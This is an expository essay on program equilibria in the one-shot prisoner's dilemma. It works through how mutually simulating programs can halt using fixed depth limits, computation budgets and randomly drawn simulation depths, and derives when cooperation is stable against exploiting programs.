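# How programs that simulate each other can stop: depth limits and randomized grounding

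## Programs that read each other's code, and why mutual simulation never ends

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs, and its output becomes its player's action. The best-known result about program games is that two selfish players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that such games could model AI agents, smart contracts and institutions with transparent rules.

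The obvious way to use another program's code is to run it and see what it outputs. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes. They can simulate each other and still stop if there is a limit on how deeply the simulations can nest, or if each program has a small chance of acting without simulating the other.

### The game without programs

In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, each of two players either cooperates, which gives the other player 3, or defects, which gives oneself 1. Neither player cares what the other earns. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

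| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching from cooperation to defection always gains a player exactly 1, since they get 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who cooperates with any positive probability would gain by cooperating less, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

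Playing several rounds does not help the players cooperate if both know the number of rounds in advance. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Their choices in the round before therefore can't change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain.

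### Submitting a program instead of an action

In the program version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives both programs' source code and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs in the table. They submit at the same time and can't revise afterwards, so the game is still played only once. Programs may randomise, which Cooper and colleagues model by giving each program a sequence of random numbers as an extra input. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this program game, meaning a set of programs, one per player, where no player gains by submitting a different one.

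The argument for defection holds the other player's action fixed. In a program game, that action can depend on the code a player submits, so the argument is no longer conclusive. The two simplest programs are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. A player who replaces CooperateBot with DefectBot may change the output of the other player's program. Two DefectBots still form an equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, but other equilibria are now possible.

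Several people reached this idea separately. Howard credited K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their programs) written on their foreheads. Howard's paper was about to go to print when Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had established the same main result in an unpublished 1984 article. Cooper and colleagues also trace the idea to a section of a 1998 work by Rubinstein. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and supplied the general theory.

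### Cooperating only with an exact copy

These early treatments share a program that compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Howard called it MIRROR, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

When both players submit the exact-copy program, the texts match and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the exact-copy program defects and the deviator earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

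Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of DefectBot and five of the exact-copy program, in which every entrant plays every other once. With the payoffs above, each DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each exact-copy program earns 3 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each DefectBot, for a total of 17.

A program can recognise its own text without being given a copy. It can't do this by quoting itself in full, because the quotation would have to include itself. Howard's solution splits the text into instructions and a quoted copy of those instructions. The program checks whether the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it inside quotation marks. Howard's appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by giving every program access to its own text.

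The comparison works on characters, which causes problems. Howard pointed out that a few extra spaces in one line make a different type of program, and that a population of such programs would split into groups that cooperate internally and defect against each other over trivial differences. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on simulating programs, gives another example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". The other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both players had the same plan, but because the texts differ, both programs defect and each player earns 1. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on an exact text, but those who write their programs independently are unlikely to produce the same one.

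One way to loosen the test is to add a list of acceptable opponents, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that programmers must then anticipate one another's programs, which is most of the original problem. Howard himself suggested comparing only the subroutines that play the prisoner's dilemma. This lets the rest of the two programs differ, but a stray space inside the subroutine still makes the comparison fail. A better test would check whether the programs do the same thing, however they are written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium* that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every pair of programs.

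### What text comparison can achieve

Text comparison is brittle, but in theory it is very powerful. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, named after similar results about repeated games. It uses each player's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 1, because the other player can defect and the best reply is to defect as well.

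According to the theorem, a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium exactly when it gives every player at least their minimax value and the players can reach it with deterministic or independently randomised strategies.

The proof extends the exact-copy program to any number of players. Everyone submits the same text, which contains each player's agreed strategy and the punishment the others carry out if that player's text differs. A player who deviates then gets at most their minimax value, which is no better than what the agreement offered.

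This guarantees many outcomes, some of them lopsided. In Oesterheld's example, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first earns 3.4 on average and the second 1.8. The second player accepts this because the first would always defect against any other program, which would then earn at most 1. The first player could cooperate as little as one third of the time, where the second earns exactly 1, but no less than that, so the outcome 4, 0 is impossible.

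Tennenholtz's theorem therefore sets the standard for less brittle programs: how many of these outcomes can they still secure?

### Running the opponent and copying it

Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann with observing that a program is both a text and a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. The exact-copy program treats its opponent only as a text. The natural fix is to treat the opponent as instructions, so that the program simulates how its opponent would play against it and then makes the same move.

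This copier cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It responds only to the opponent's output, so spaces and variable names in the opponent's code don't affect it. Against a deterministic opponent that halts, the two actions always match, so the opponent earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Oesterheld notes that the scheme would work if the players moved in turn, because the second player's best response to a copier is a program that cooperates with it.

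But the players submit simultaneously, and both may submit copiers. Call the two programs A and B.

1. The computer starts A, with B as its opponent. A must first run B against A.
2. That starts B, with A as its opponent. B must first run A against B.
3. That starts A, with B as its opponent, which is the computation from step 1 over again. The first one has not yet returned an answer.

Each call opens another call inside it and can return only after that inner call returns. There is no innermost call, so none of them ever returns. A faster computer only gets deeper into the stack. Howard described this in 1988 as an infinite regress.

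If program A does whatever B does, and B does whatever A does, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes. Running the programs produces neither, because each keeps calling the other. If B instead does the opposite of whatever A does, no pair of actions is consistent, but the programs still call each other without end.

The players' payoffs in such a case are a matter of convention. Cooper and colleagues leave them undefined. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) gives both players a payoff of zero when neither program produces an action, so two copiers, though built to cooperate, would do worse than two DefectBots.

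### Why no test catches every loop

One response is to change the rules of the game. Tennenholtz allows only programs in a language without loops, so every program halts. The language has assignments, comparisons, if-then-else statements and a final choice of action, but no instruction for running another program, so nobody could write a copier in it. Fortnow allows arbitrary programs but shrinks a player's payoff by a constant factor for every step of computation. This gives players a reason to submit programs that finish, but two copiers would still never finish.

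A second response would be to test whether a simulation will end before running it, and to act without it if it won't. No such test can work for all programs. Suppose a test T could always correctly determine, for any two programs, whether the first halts when the second is its opponent. Someone could then write a program Z that, against any opponent M, applies T to Z and M. If the result is that Z halts, Z loops forever. If the result is that Z does not halt, Z defects and stops. T is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. This is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

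Some loops are still easy to spot. A deterministic copier that kept a record of unfinished calls could detect in step 3 that the call from step 1 had repeated, and stop. An opponent can defeat that check by adding one space to the code it passes along at each call, so that the regress continues without any call exactly repeating an earlier one.

No general test can determine when simulating is safe, so a copier needs a built-in rule for when to stop simulating and act anyway. The action the copier then outputs is its default action.

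Howard sketched an early rule of this kind, in which a program simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's action if the simulation has produced one by then, and defects otherwise. This program always halts, but two copies of it playing each other both run out of steps and defect. Simulating a program takes at least as many steps as running it, plus some overhead. If either copy finished its simulation within N steps, it would have run a complete copy of its own computation in less time than that computation takes, which is impossible.

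### Five questions for a stopping rule

Programs that escape the exact-copy problem are usually praised as "robust". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) build programs that search for proofs about each other, and they use "robust" to mean that cooperation does not require identical source code. Oesterheld (2018) introduced the random stopping rule in *Robust program equilibrium*, but told Filan that robustness here is an intuitive aim, not a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. A game theorist who came to the Cooper team's conference poster found this strange. Because the term has no agreed definition, it is safer to ask about particular properties one at a time.

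1. Does the program halt against itself? For a program that uses random numbers, halting with probability 1 is enough.

2. Does it cooperate with itself? Howard's step-limited program shows that a rule can pass the first test and fail this one.

3. Can an opponent gain by deviating? If some other program earns more against it than a second copy would, then two copies are not an equilibrium, however well they get on. A stopping rule invites this sort of trouble, because the opponent can read the rule too.

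4. Does it treat programs that behave alike alike? The exact-copy program does not, and a program that uses its opponent's code only by running it comes much closer. "Behaving alike" needs some care, though. Filan points out that Oesterheld's two reworded programs, which look equivalent, do behave differently: each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

5. How much can it lose to a hostile opponent? LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent ever defects while the program cooperates. The exact-copy program passes, since it cooperates only with a twin, and so it never earns less than its minimax value of 1. A program whose default action is to cooperate may sometimes earn 0 instead, and then it matters how often an opponent can bring that about.

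## A fixed limit on the depth of simulation

The simplest way to stop two copiers from calling each other forever is to number them. Each copier carries a number, and in the simulations it starts, its place is taken by a copy with the number lowered by one. At zero the copier stops simulating and outputs its default action. Writing F_k for the copier with number k, the whole family has a two-line definition:

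- F_0 always cooperates.
- For every k from 1 upwards, F_k does what its opponent would do against F_(k-1).

F_0 is therefore the same program as CooperateBot. F_1 runs its opponent against F_0 and copies the result, F_2 does the same with F_1, and so on. The programs' texts differ only in the number, so F_100 takes no more writing than F_1. To start a simulation, a program has to produce its own text with the number lowered by one, which it can do using Howard's trick of splitting a program into instructions and a quotation.

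The copier that never stops runs its opponent against the copier itself, while F_k runs its opponent against a slightly different program, F_(k-1). This difference allows the simulation to end, but it also gives opponents a way to exploit F_k.

### Why any two copiers cooperate

Suppose one player submits F_2 and the other submits F_3. To find out what F_2 does, follow the calls:

1. F_2 runs F_3 against F_1.
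2. F_3, now facing F_1, runs F_1 against F_2.
3. F_1, now facing F_2, runs F_2 against F_0.
4. F_2, now facing F_0, runs F_0 against F_1.
5. F_0 cooperates without simulating anything.

Each program in the chain copies the result of the call it made, so the cooperation in step 5 passes back up to step 1 and F_2 cooperates. Starting from F_3 takes one more simulation and also ends with F_0.

The same argument works for any two copiers F_j and F_k. Each new simulation lowers either j or k by one and leaves the other unchanged, so their sum falls by one each time. The sum can't fall below zero, so the chain must end. It can only end at F_0, because every other copier starts another simulation. F_0 cooperates and every program above it in the chain copies that, so both players' programs cooperate.

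The simulation depth is the number of nested simulations before some program acts without simulating. When F_k plays a copy of itself, this depth is 2k. Each call makes at most one further call, so the work grows in proportion to k.

The proof depends only on how the programs count down and what they do at zero. Two programmers can write their copiers independently, in different styles and with different depth limits, and the copiers will still cooperate. The exact-copy program would defect in all of these cases. Like the copier that never stops, F_k cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, provided that k is at least 1. It also defects against the exact-copy program.

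The programmers still have to agree on the default action. The proof's reasoning would also apply if F_0 defected instead of cooperating. The chain of calls would be the same, but the program at the end would defect and every program above it would copy that, so every pair of copiers would end in mutual defection.

### When the defaults clash

Now suppose that one player's copier cooperates by default and the other's defects. Call the second kind X_k:

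- X_0 is DefectBot.
- For every k from 1 upwards, X_k cooperates exactly when its opponent would cooperate with X_(k-1).

When F_k plays X_m, the calls alternate between the two families, and k and m count down in turn. The first program to reach zero takes its default action, and the programs above it copy that action. If k is smaller than m, the chain reaches F_0 first, whichever player's program starts it, so both programs cooperate. If k is larger than m, the chain reaches X_0 first, and both defect.

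The result is different when the two numbers are equal. The chain that begins with F_k reaches F_0 before X_0, so F_k cooperates. The chain that begins with X_k reaches X_0 first, so X_k defects. Each program plays its own default, so the player who submitted X_k earns 4 and the other earns 0.

The payoffs for the first few programs are as follows, with the X player's first:

| | F_0 | F_1 | F_2 | F_3 |
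|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| X_1 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| X_2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| X_3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

The first row shows the familiar result that DefectBot exploits CooperateBot but does not exploit any program that simulates its opponent. Lower rows repeat this pattern, shifted one step further.

The entries for k = 1 and k = 2 are short enough to check by hand. Start with F_1 against X_1.

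- F_1 runs X_1 against F_0. There, X_1 runs F_0 against X_0. F_0 cooperates, so X_1 cooperates with F_0, and F_1 cooperates.
- X_1 runs F_1 against X_0. There, F_1 runs X_0 against F_0. X_0 defects, so F_1 defects against X_0, and X_1 defects.

The F_1 player gets 0 and the X_1 player gets 4. These results can then be reused for F_2 against X_2.

- F_2 runs X_2 against F_1. There, X_2 runs F_1 against X_1. F_1 cooperates with X_1, as just calculated, so X_2 cooperates with F_1, and F_2 cooperates.
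- X_2 runs F_2 against X_1. There, F_2 runs X_1 against F_1. X_1 defects against F_1, so F_2 defects against X_1, and X_2 defects.

The general claim is that X_k cooperates with F_j exactly when j is below k. The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 the claim holds because X_0 never cooperates and no copier has a number below 0. Suppose it holds for X_(k-1). By definition, X_k does what F_j would do against X_(k-1), which leaves two cases:

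- If j is 0, F_0 cooperates, so X_k cooperates. This fits the claim because 0 is below k.
- If j is at least 1, F_j does what X_(k-1) would do against F_(j-1). By assumption, X_(k-1) cooperates there exactly when j-1 is below k-1, which is the same as j being below k.

F_0 cooperates with everything. When j is at least 1, F_j does what X_k would do against F_(j-1). Since X_k cooperates with F_j exactly when j is less than k, F_j cooperates with X_k exactly when j is at most k. The two programs act differently only when j equals k, where F_k cooperates and X_k doesn't.

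### Why mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium

Two players who both submit F_k earn 3 each. Either could earn 4 by submitting X_k instead, so the pair is not a program equilibrium. The same is true if the players choose different numbers, because a player who faces F_k gains by switching from any copier to X_k.

No program equilibrium contains F_k, whatever program it is paired with. The player facing F_k could earn 4, the highest payoff in the game, by submitting X_k, so in any equilibrium they must already be earning 4. That requires F_k to cooperate for certain and its opponent to defect for certain, which leaves the player who submitted F_k with 0. That player would do better with DefectBot, which never earns less than 1.

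Making defection the default doesn't solve this either. When k is at least 1, an opponent that cooperates with X_(k-1) and defects against X_k earns 4 from X_k in the same way. Of the two families, only X_0, which is DefectBot, can be part of an equilibrium.

The problem is that F_k checks only one of the two behaviours that determine its opponent's payoff. The opponent earns 3 if it would cooperate with F_(k-1), because F_k checks this and then cooperates. It earns 1 more if it defects against F_k, which F_k doesn't check. Adding that check would bring back the endless loop, because F_k would have to run the opponent against F_k itself.

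A simpler program than X_k can also earn 4 against F_k, by defecting if its opponent's text is that of F_k and cooperating otherwise. But X_k only runs its opponent's code and never reads it, so scrambling the code of F_k or rewriting it in another style would give no protection against X_k.

However, both of these exploiters have the number k built in. A player who guesses k too high ends up cooperating, which is why X_2 gains nothing extra from F_1 in the table. Guessing too low loses cooperation the player could have had. Against F_3, mutual defection leaves X_2 with 1 instead of the 3 that an ordinary copier would have earned.

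A program can read the number in its opponent's code and adjust its move, but no deterministic program can exploit two copiers with consecutive numbers. When the program actually plays F_7, it reads a 7, and when F_7 simulates it, it reads a 6. To exploit F_7, it must therefore defect when it reads a 7 and cooperate when it reads a 6. To exploit F_8, it must cooperate when it reads a 7, and a deterministic program can't both defect and cooperate on the same number.

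A program can exploit at most every other copier. For example, a program that defects when it sees an odd number and cooperates when it sees an even one earns 4 against F_1, F_3, F_5 and so on. Against F_2, F_4 and F_6, it sees an odd number in the simulation and defects, so the copier defects in the real game, where the program sees an even number, cooperates and earns 0.

How much the weakness matters depends on what opponents know. In an equilibrium, a player who knows the other player's program exactly cannot gain by changing their own, and F_k does not meet this condition for any k. In a contest between strangers, F_7 might still do well because nobody thought to submit X_7.

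### Two programs that stop after one simulation

F_1 is simple enough that people have written it more than once. In 2013 the online forum LessWrong hosted a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs written in the programming language Scheme, in which each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement included a sample entry that runs the opponent against one particular program that always cooperates, then cooperates if the opponent did and defects otherwise. This entry is F_1, so X_1 exploits it.

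In the public discussion before the same tournament's deadline, one contestant proposed the rest of the family, in which a copier of rank N simulates its opponent against the copier of rank N-1 and copies the opponent's move. The contestant also pointed out that a program can beat the rank-N copier by cooperating with rank N-1 and defecting against rank N. Oesterheld described the same programs to Filan as a set from which a player could pick at random.

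F_1 reappeared in an August 2026 post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, under the name NiceProbeSimulator. The post's aim was to avoid long chains of simulations by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't exploit a program it predicts will cooperate. If nice programs could recognise one another, they could cooperate without working out what each would do in reply to the other. NiceProbeSimulator tests for niceness by running the opponent against CooperateBot, and cooperates if the opponent does.

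The post then gives a program called AntiNiceProbeSimulator that defeats it. It runs its opponent with nothing where the opponent's opponent should be. It then copies the resulting action, or defects if the run produces an error.

CooperateBot ignores its input, so it cooperates even when it receives nothing, and the exploiter cooperates with it. NiceProbeSimulator tries to run the missing program, which causes an error, so the exploiter defects against it. But NiceProbeSimulator only tests how the exploiter treats CooperateBot. The exploiter cooperates in that test, so NiceProbeSimulator cooperates and earns 0.

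This exploiter gets the same results against the copiers as X_1 does, but by a different method. It cooperates with F_0 and exploits F_1. It can't exploit F_2, because F_2 runs it against F_1, finds that it defects, and defects in return. The same problem recurs one level up, where X_2 exploits F_2.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* concludes that an opponent can always spot a test against a naive strategy, one that ignores its opponent. The opponent can see which program it faces, so it can behave well in the test and differently in the real game. The calculation with X_k shows that the same problem arises with strategies that aren't naive. F_6 takes its opponent into account, yet an opponent of F_7 can behave well towards F_6 and defect against F_7. This is possible because the program in the test differs from the program in the game, and the opponent knows in advance which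 is which.

### Passing down a budget of steps

Each player chooses the number in F_k as part of their program. The depth limit can also be made part of the game. In a comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a reader proposes giving each program "gas", an allowance of computation steps. A program that simulates another has to give it some of its own gas, and the simulated program can pass on part of what it received to the programs it simulates.

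When two copies of Howard's step-limited program play each other, they always run out of steps and defect. Gas fixes this by giving the simulated copy a smaller allowance than the program that runs it. The copy stops sooner and returns an answer while the outer program still has enough steps left to use that answer. If each program keeps 10 steps for its own work and passes on the rest, an allowance of 1,000 steps runs out after about a hundred levels.

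Suppose, for simplicity, that each simulation uses one unit of budget and that both programs start with 10 units. A budget copier cooperates if it has 0 units. Otherwise it runs its opponent with one unit fewer and copies the result. When two budget copiers meet, the budget falls from 10 to 0, the innermost program cooperates, and the others copy it. The players no longer have to choose a depth because the budget sets the limit.

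The two copiers still need the same default action. Suppose one cooperates when the budget reaches 0 and the other defects. The programs alternate as the budget falls, so with 10 units, the program that starts a chain also ends it. Each copier therefore plays its own default, and the player whose program defects by default exploits the other and earns 4. Adding one unit reverses the exploitation. With 11 units, each chain ends with the other player's program, so each copier plays the other's default, and the player whose program cooperates by default earns 4.

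The more serious problem is that programs can read their budgets. A program with 10 units must be playing the real game, because every simulation has 9 or fewer. A program can therefore defect when it has 10 units and cooperate when it has fewer. The budget copier simulates this program with 9 units, gets cooperation as the output, and cooperates. In the real game the program has 10 units, so it defects and earns 4.

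To exploit F_7, a player must know that the number is 7. The starting budget, however, is part of the rules of the game, so both players know it. The same exploiter works against every program that relies on simulations run with a smaller budget.

Budgets of this kind therefore rule out cooperation for simulationist programs, which use their opponents' code only by running it. Suppose one of two such programs sometimes cooperates on a full budget. Its player could switch to a program that behaves identically on any smaller budget but always defects on a full one. The other program can only observe behaviour on smaller budgets, so it can't detect the change and acts as before. The player who switched gains 1 whenever their old program would have cooperated, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, both programs must always defect.

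The argument has two conditions, and cooperation can return if either fails. One is that programs get information about each other only by running each other. The exact-copy program instead compares whole texts, which include the instructions for a full budget, so replacing those instructions would make it defect. Two exact-copy programs therefore still form a cooperative equilibrium in the game with gas, provided the budget covers the comparison.

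The other condition is that simulated programs receive their true budget. A program could contain its own interpreter, run its opponent's code inside it, and report a full budget of 10 regardless of the true budget. The exploiter would then defect in the simulation as it does in the real game, and the interpreting program could defect in reply.

But when two of these interpreting programs meet, each shows the other a full budget at every level of simulation. No simulated program can detect that it should stop, so the simulations continue until the real budget is nearly gone. Each program then has to act without having learned anything about the other. If it defects, the result is the same as with Howard's step-limited program. If it cooperates, any opponent slow enough to use up the budget can defect and earn 4.

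### The last round of a known number

The weakness in both kinds of limit is closely related to the argument against cooperation in a repeated game of known length. The simulations can be read as rounds of an imagined repeated game, starting with the innermost. F_0 plays first and cooperates. F_1 plays second and copies the opponent's first-round move against F_0. F_2 plays third and copies the opponent's second-round move against F_1. If we number the rounds as time steps starting from 1, the real game between F_k and its opponent is the last round, at time step k+1.

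Seen this way, X_k plays like a shrewd player against an opponent who copies the previous move. It cooperates in every round before the last, then defects when the copier can no longer respond. The program that defects on a full budget does the same. An exploiter only needs to know which round is the last, which it can work out from k or the starting budget.

A known limit harms cooperation more in a program game than in an ordinary repeated game. In a repeated game of ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 each. If one defects only in the last round, that player earns 31 and the other still earns 27. Ruling out cooperation completely requires reasoning backwards from the last round to the first.

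In a program game, only the last round counts toward the players' payoffs, because the earlier ones happen inside simulations. Defecting in that round gives a player 4 instead of 3 and leaves the other with 0. The earlier rounds matter only because they can influence the last, so there is no need to work backwards.

A larger limit therefore doesn't help. F_1000 is as exploitable as F_1 by an opponent who knows the limit, and the top level of a million-unit budget is as recognisable as that of a 10-unit budget. In Howard's account of the repeated game, cooperation becomes possible when the players don't know which round will be the last. A copier can create the same uncertainty by drawing its depth at random.

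## Hiding the depth by drawing it at random

In February 2026 Oesterheld described to Filan a way to randomise the depth without putting randomness inside the programs. The player draws a number j before the game and submits the copier F_j, which is CooperateBot when j is 0.

The copiers themselves are unchanged, so any two of them still stop and cooperate.

The draw hides j from the opposing player but not from the opposing program, which can read it in the source code of F_j. The player has to submit a program before the draw is revealed, and so can't know which exploiter X_j to send. The program also can't distinguish the real game from a simulation. If it reads a 7, it may be in the real game against F_7, or F_8 may be simulating it against F_7. Its input is the same in both cases, so it must act the same way in both.

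### When defection stops paying

Oesterheld didn't tell Filan which ways of drawing j make cooperation stable. The derivation below, which is not Oesterheld's, relies only on the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

Let p_j be the probability that the player draws j. Start with an opponent that cooperates with every copier. Every copier cooperates with it in return, so it earns 3. Now suppose its player changes one thing, so that it defects when it faces F_7. The effect depends on the draw:

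- With probability p_7 the player drew 7. F_7 has tested the opponent only against F_6, so it still cooperates, and the opponent earns 4 instead of 3.
- With probability p_8 the player drew 8. F_8 runs the opponent against F_7, finds that it defects, and defects too. The opponent, which still cooperates with F_8, earns 0 instead of 3.
- For any other draw nothing changes.

On average the opponent gains p_7 and loses 3p_8. The same reasoning applies at every depth, so defecting against a single depth never pays exactly when

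p_j ≤ 3p_(j+1) for every j.

An opponent can't get around this by defecting against several depths at once. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player's own defection always raises their payoff by 1 and the other player's defection always lowers it by 3, so the effects add up. An opponent's average payoff is 3, plus p_j − 3p_(j+1) for each depth j it defects against. If none of those terms is positive, no opponent can average more than 3, even one that randomises, because its average payoff is an average of what deterministic opponents earn.

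If both players draw their copiers with probabilities that meet the condition, each earns 3 and neither can gain by submitting anything else, so they are in equilibrium. The two players don't need to use the same probabilities.

The opponent's reply to F_j matters only if the player drew j or j+1. The condition requires that at least a quarter of those cases be draws of j+1, in which the opponent is being tested. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If cooperating gave the other player 2 instead of 3, the condition would be p_j ≤ 2p_(j+1), and at least a third of those cases would have to be tests.

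### Which distributions work

A player who never draws a number above some limit can't meet the condition. At the largest depth j, p_j is positive and p_(j+1) is zero, so an opponent can defect there without losing anything. Suppose the player draws evenly from 0 to 9. Every depth below 9 is safe, since 0.1 is less than 0.3, but no program in the draw checks how the opponent treats F_9, so the exploiter X_9 earns 3.1 on average. Always submitting the same F_k is the extreme case, where the exploiter gains a full point.

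For the same reason, a player who gives some depth a positive probability must give every greater depth one too. They can still leave out the lowest depths. A player who never draws 0 never submits CooperateBot, so DefectBot earns only 1 against them.

Each depth must also be at least a third as likely as the one before it, so having no largest depth is not enough. The Poisson distribution has no largest value, but its probabilities shrink faster and faster. With a mean of 5, it violates the condition from depth 15 upwards. An opponent that defects only at those depths gains just 0.00002 or so, but that is enough to break the equilibrium.

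The geometric distribution avoids this because its probabilities shrink by the same factor at every step. The player starts at 0 and repeatedly either stops, with probability ε, or adds 1 and continues, so depth j has probability p_j = ε(1−ε)^j. The factor is 1−ε, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ 3(1−ε), or ε ≤ 2/3.

The table compares a stopping chance of 1/2, which is stable, with one of 4/5, which is not. The "change" columns show how an opponent's average payoff changes if it defects against that depth.

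| Depth | Probability, ε = 1/2 | Change | Probability, ε = 4/5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.8 | +0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.16 | +0.064 |
| 2 | 0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.032 | +0.0128 |
| All depths together | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.4 |

DefectBot defects against every depth, so it earns 2.5 when ε is 1/2 and 3.4 when ε is 4/5. In the unstable case it is the best reply, because the player submits CooperateBot so often that DefectBot's gains against it outweigh its losses against the other programs. When ε is 2/3, all the changes are zero and every program earns 3.

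A smaller ε also protects the player against hostile opponents. Against DefectBot, the player earns 0 if they drew 0 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1−ε. No opponent can reduce the average of a player with a geometric draw below this. If an opponent switches from defecting to cooperating against some depth j, the player gains 3 when they drew j and loses at most 1 when they drew j+1, and drawing j+1 is less likely than drawing j. But a smaller ε makes simulations longer. The average draw is (1−ε)/ε, which is 1 when ε is 1/2 and 99 when ε is 1/100.

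### What a largest depth costs

A real computer has finite memory, so in practice there is a largest depth. How much an opponent can gain from this limit depends on how likely the player is to draw that depth.

Suppose the player uses a geometric distribution but never submits anything deeper than F_50. They could treat every higher draw as a 50, or draw again until the number is 50 or less. In both cases, for the values of ε below, depth 50 is the only one where defection pays. The opponent's average gain equals the probability that the player submits F_50:

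| ε | Higher draws count as 50 | Player draws again |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0000000000000009 | 0.0000000000000004 |
| 1/10 | 0.0052 | 0.0005 |
| 1/100 | 0.605 | 0.015 |

With ε at 1/2, the equilibrium fails only in the strict sense, because a special program would gain less than a trillionth of a point, too little to be worth writing. With ε at 1/100, treating higher draws as 50 is a serious mistake. The player then submits F_50 in about 60% of games, and X_50 earns 3.6. Keeping the gain below a millionth of a point with the same ε and method would take a limit of about 1,375. A player who chooses a small ε to lose little to DefectBot therefore needs a much higher limit.

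Cooper and colleagues encounter the same problem in an appendix about where programs could get shared random numbers. In their design, the programs receive a common sequence of random numbers, and the position of the first number below ε determines their time step. A program that simulates others removes numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it to them, so they run on earlier time steps.

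If nobody outside the game supplies such a sequence, the players can create one themselves. Each player writes a random k-bit string, called a seed, into their program. The programs combine the seeds with XOR, which gives 1 at each position where two strings differ and 0 where they match. They then expand the result into a long sequence that looks random.

XOR prevents any one player from controlling the outcome. If one player's bits are fair coin flips, the combined bits are too, whatever the other player writes. A player who could set the seed alone would pick one that leads to a very late time step and submit a program that defects there.

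But k bits can produce at most 2^k different sequences, so there must be a largest time step. A program on that step can defect safely because it can't be in a simulation, just like a program with a full budget of gas.

Cooper and colleagues give two reasons why this may not matter much. The possible gain goes to zero as the seeds get longer, and finding the greatest time step would require computing every possible sequence, which they hope would take too much computation. A 128-bit seed allows about 3 × 10^38 sequences. With ε at 1/2, the greatest time step would be around 128, and the chance of reaching it would be about one in 10^38.

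They leave the details to future work, but if a simulated program can still read the original seeds in the code it receives, it can rebuild the full sequence and compare it with the shortened one. It can then detect that it is in a simulation, however long the seeds are.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

All of these copiers cooperate with CooperateBot, earning their player 3 when defecting would earn 4. Filan told Oesterheld that this seemed "pretty sad". In a LessWrong post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire made the same complaint about a program that searches for proofs. LaVictoire argued that anything in nature that doesn't predict your actions behaves like CooperateBot or DefectBot, and that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

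Oesterheld replied that a program facing CooperateBot may not be in the real game. The other player may have drawn 1, in which case F_1 is running the program against CooperateBot to see what it does. If the other player draws with ε = 1/2, defecting against CooperateBot gains 0.5 on average but loses 0.75.

This also limits the conclusion of *A failed solution to open-source game theory* that an opponent can always tell a test against a naive strategy, such as CooperateBot, from the real game. The conclusion holds if nobody would submit the naive strategy for real. If players sometimes do submit CooperateBot, an opponent that recognises it can't tell from that alone whether the game is real.

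The disagreement is about how common such tests are. Suppose some of a program's possible opponents cooperate unconditionally, and others, like F_1, run it against CooperateBot and copy the result. Defecting against CooperateBot gains the program 1 in each game with an unconditional cooperator and loses it 3 in each game with a tester. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if testers are at least a third as common as unconditional cooperators.

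Filan and LaVictoire are clearly right about rocks. Filan's example was a water bottle, and Oesterheld suggested asking whether anyone has a reason to simulate what you would do to the bottle and then act on the result. Normally nobody does, so you lose nothing by defecting.

Oesterheld also conceded that in a real tournament one should mostly exploit these programs. He guessed that perhaps 30% of entries would not do anything useful. If all of those cooperated unconditionally, at least 10% of entries would have to be testers to make cooperation worthwhile, and he expected very few testers.

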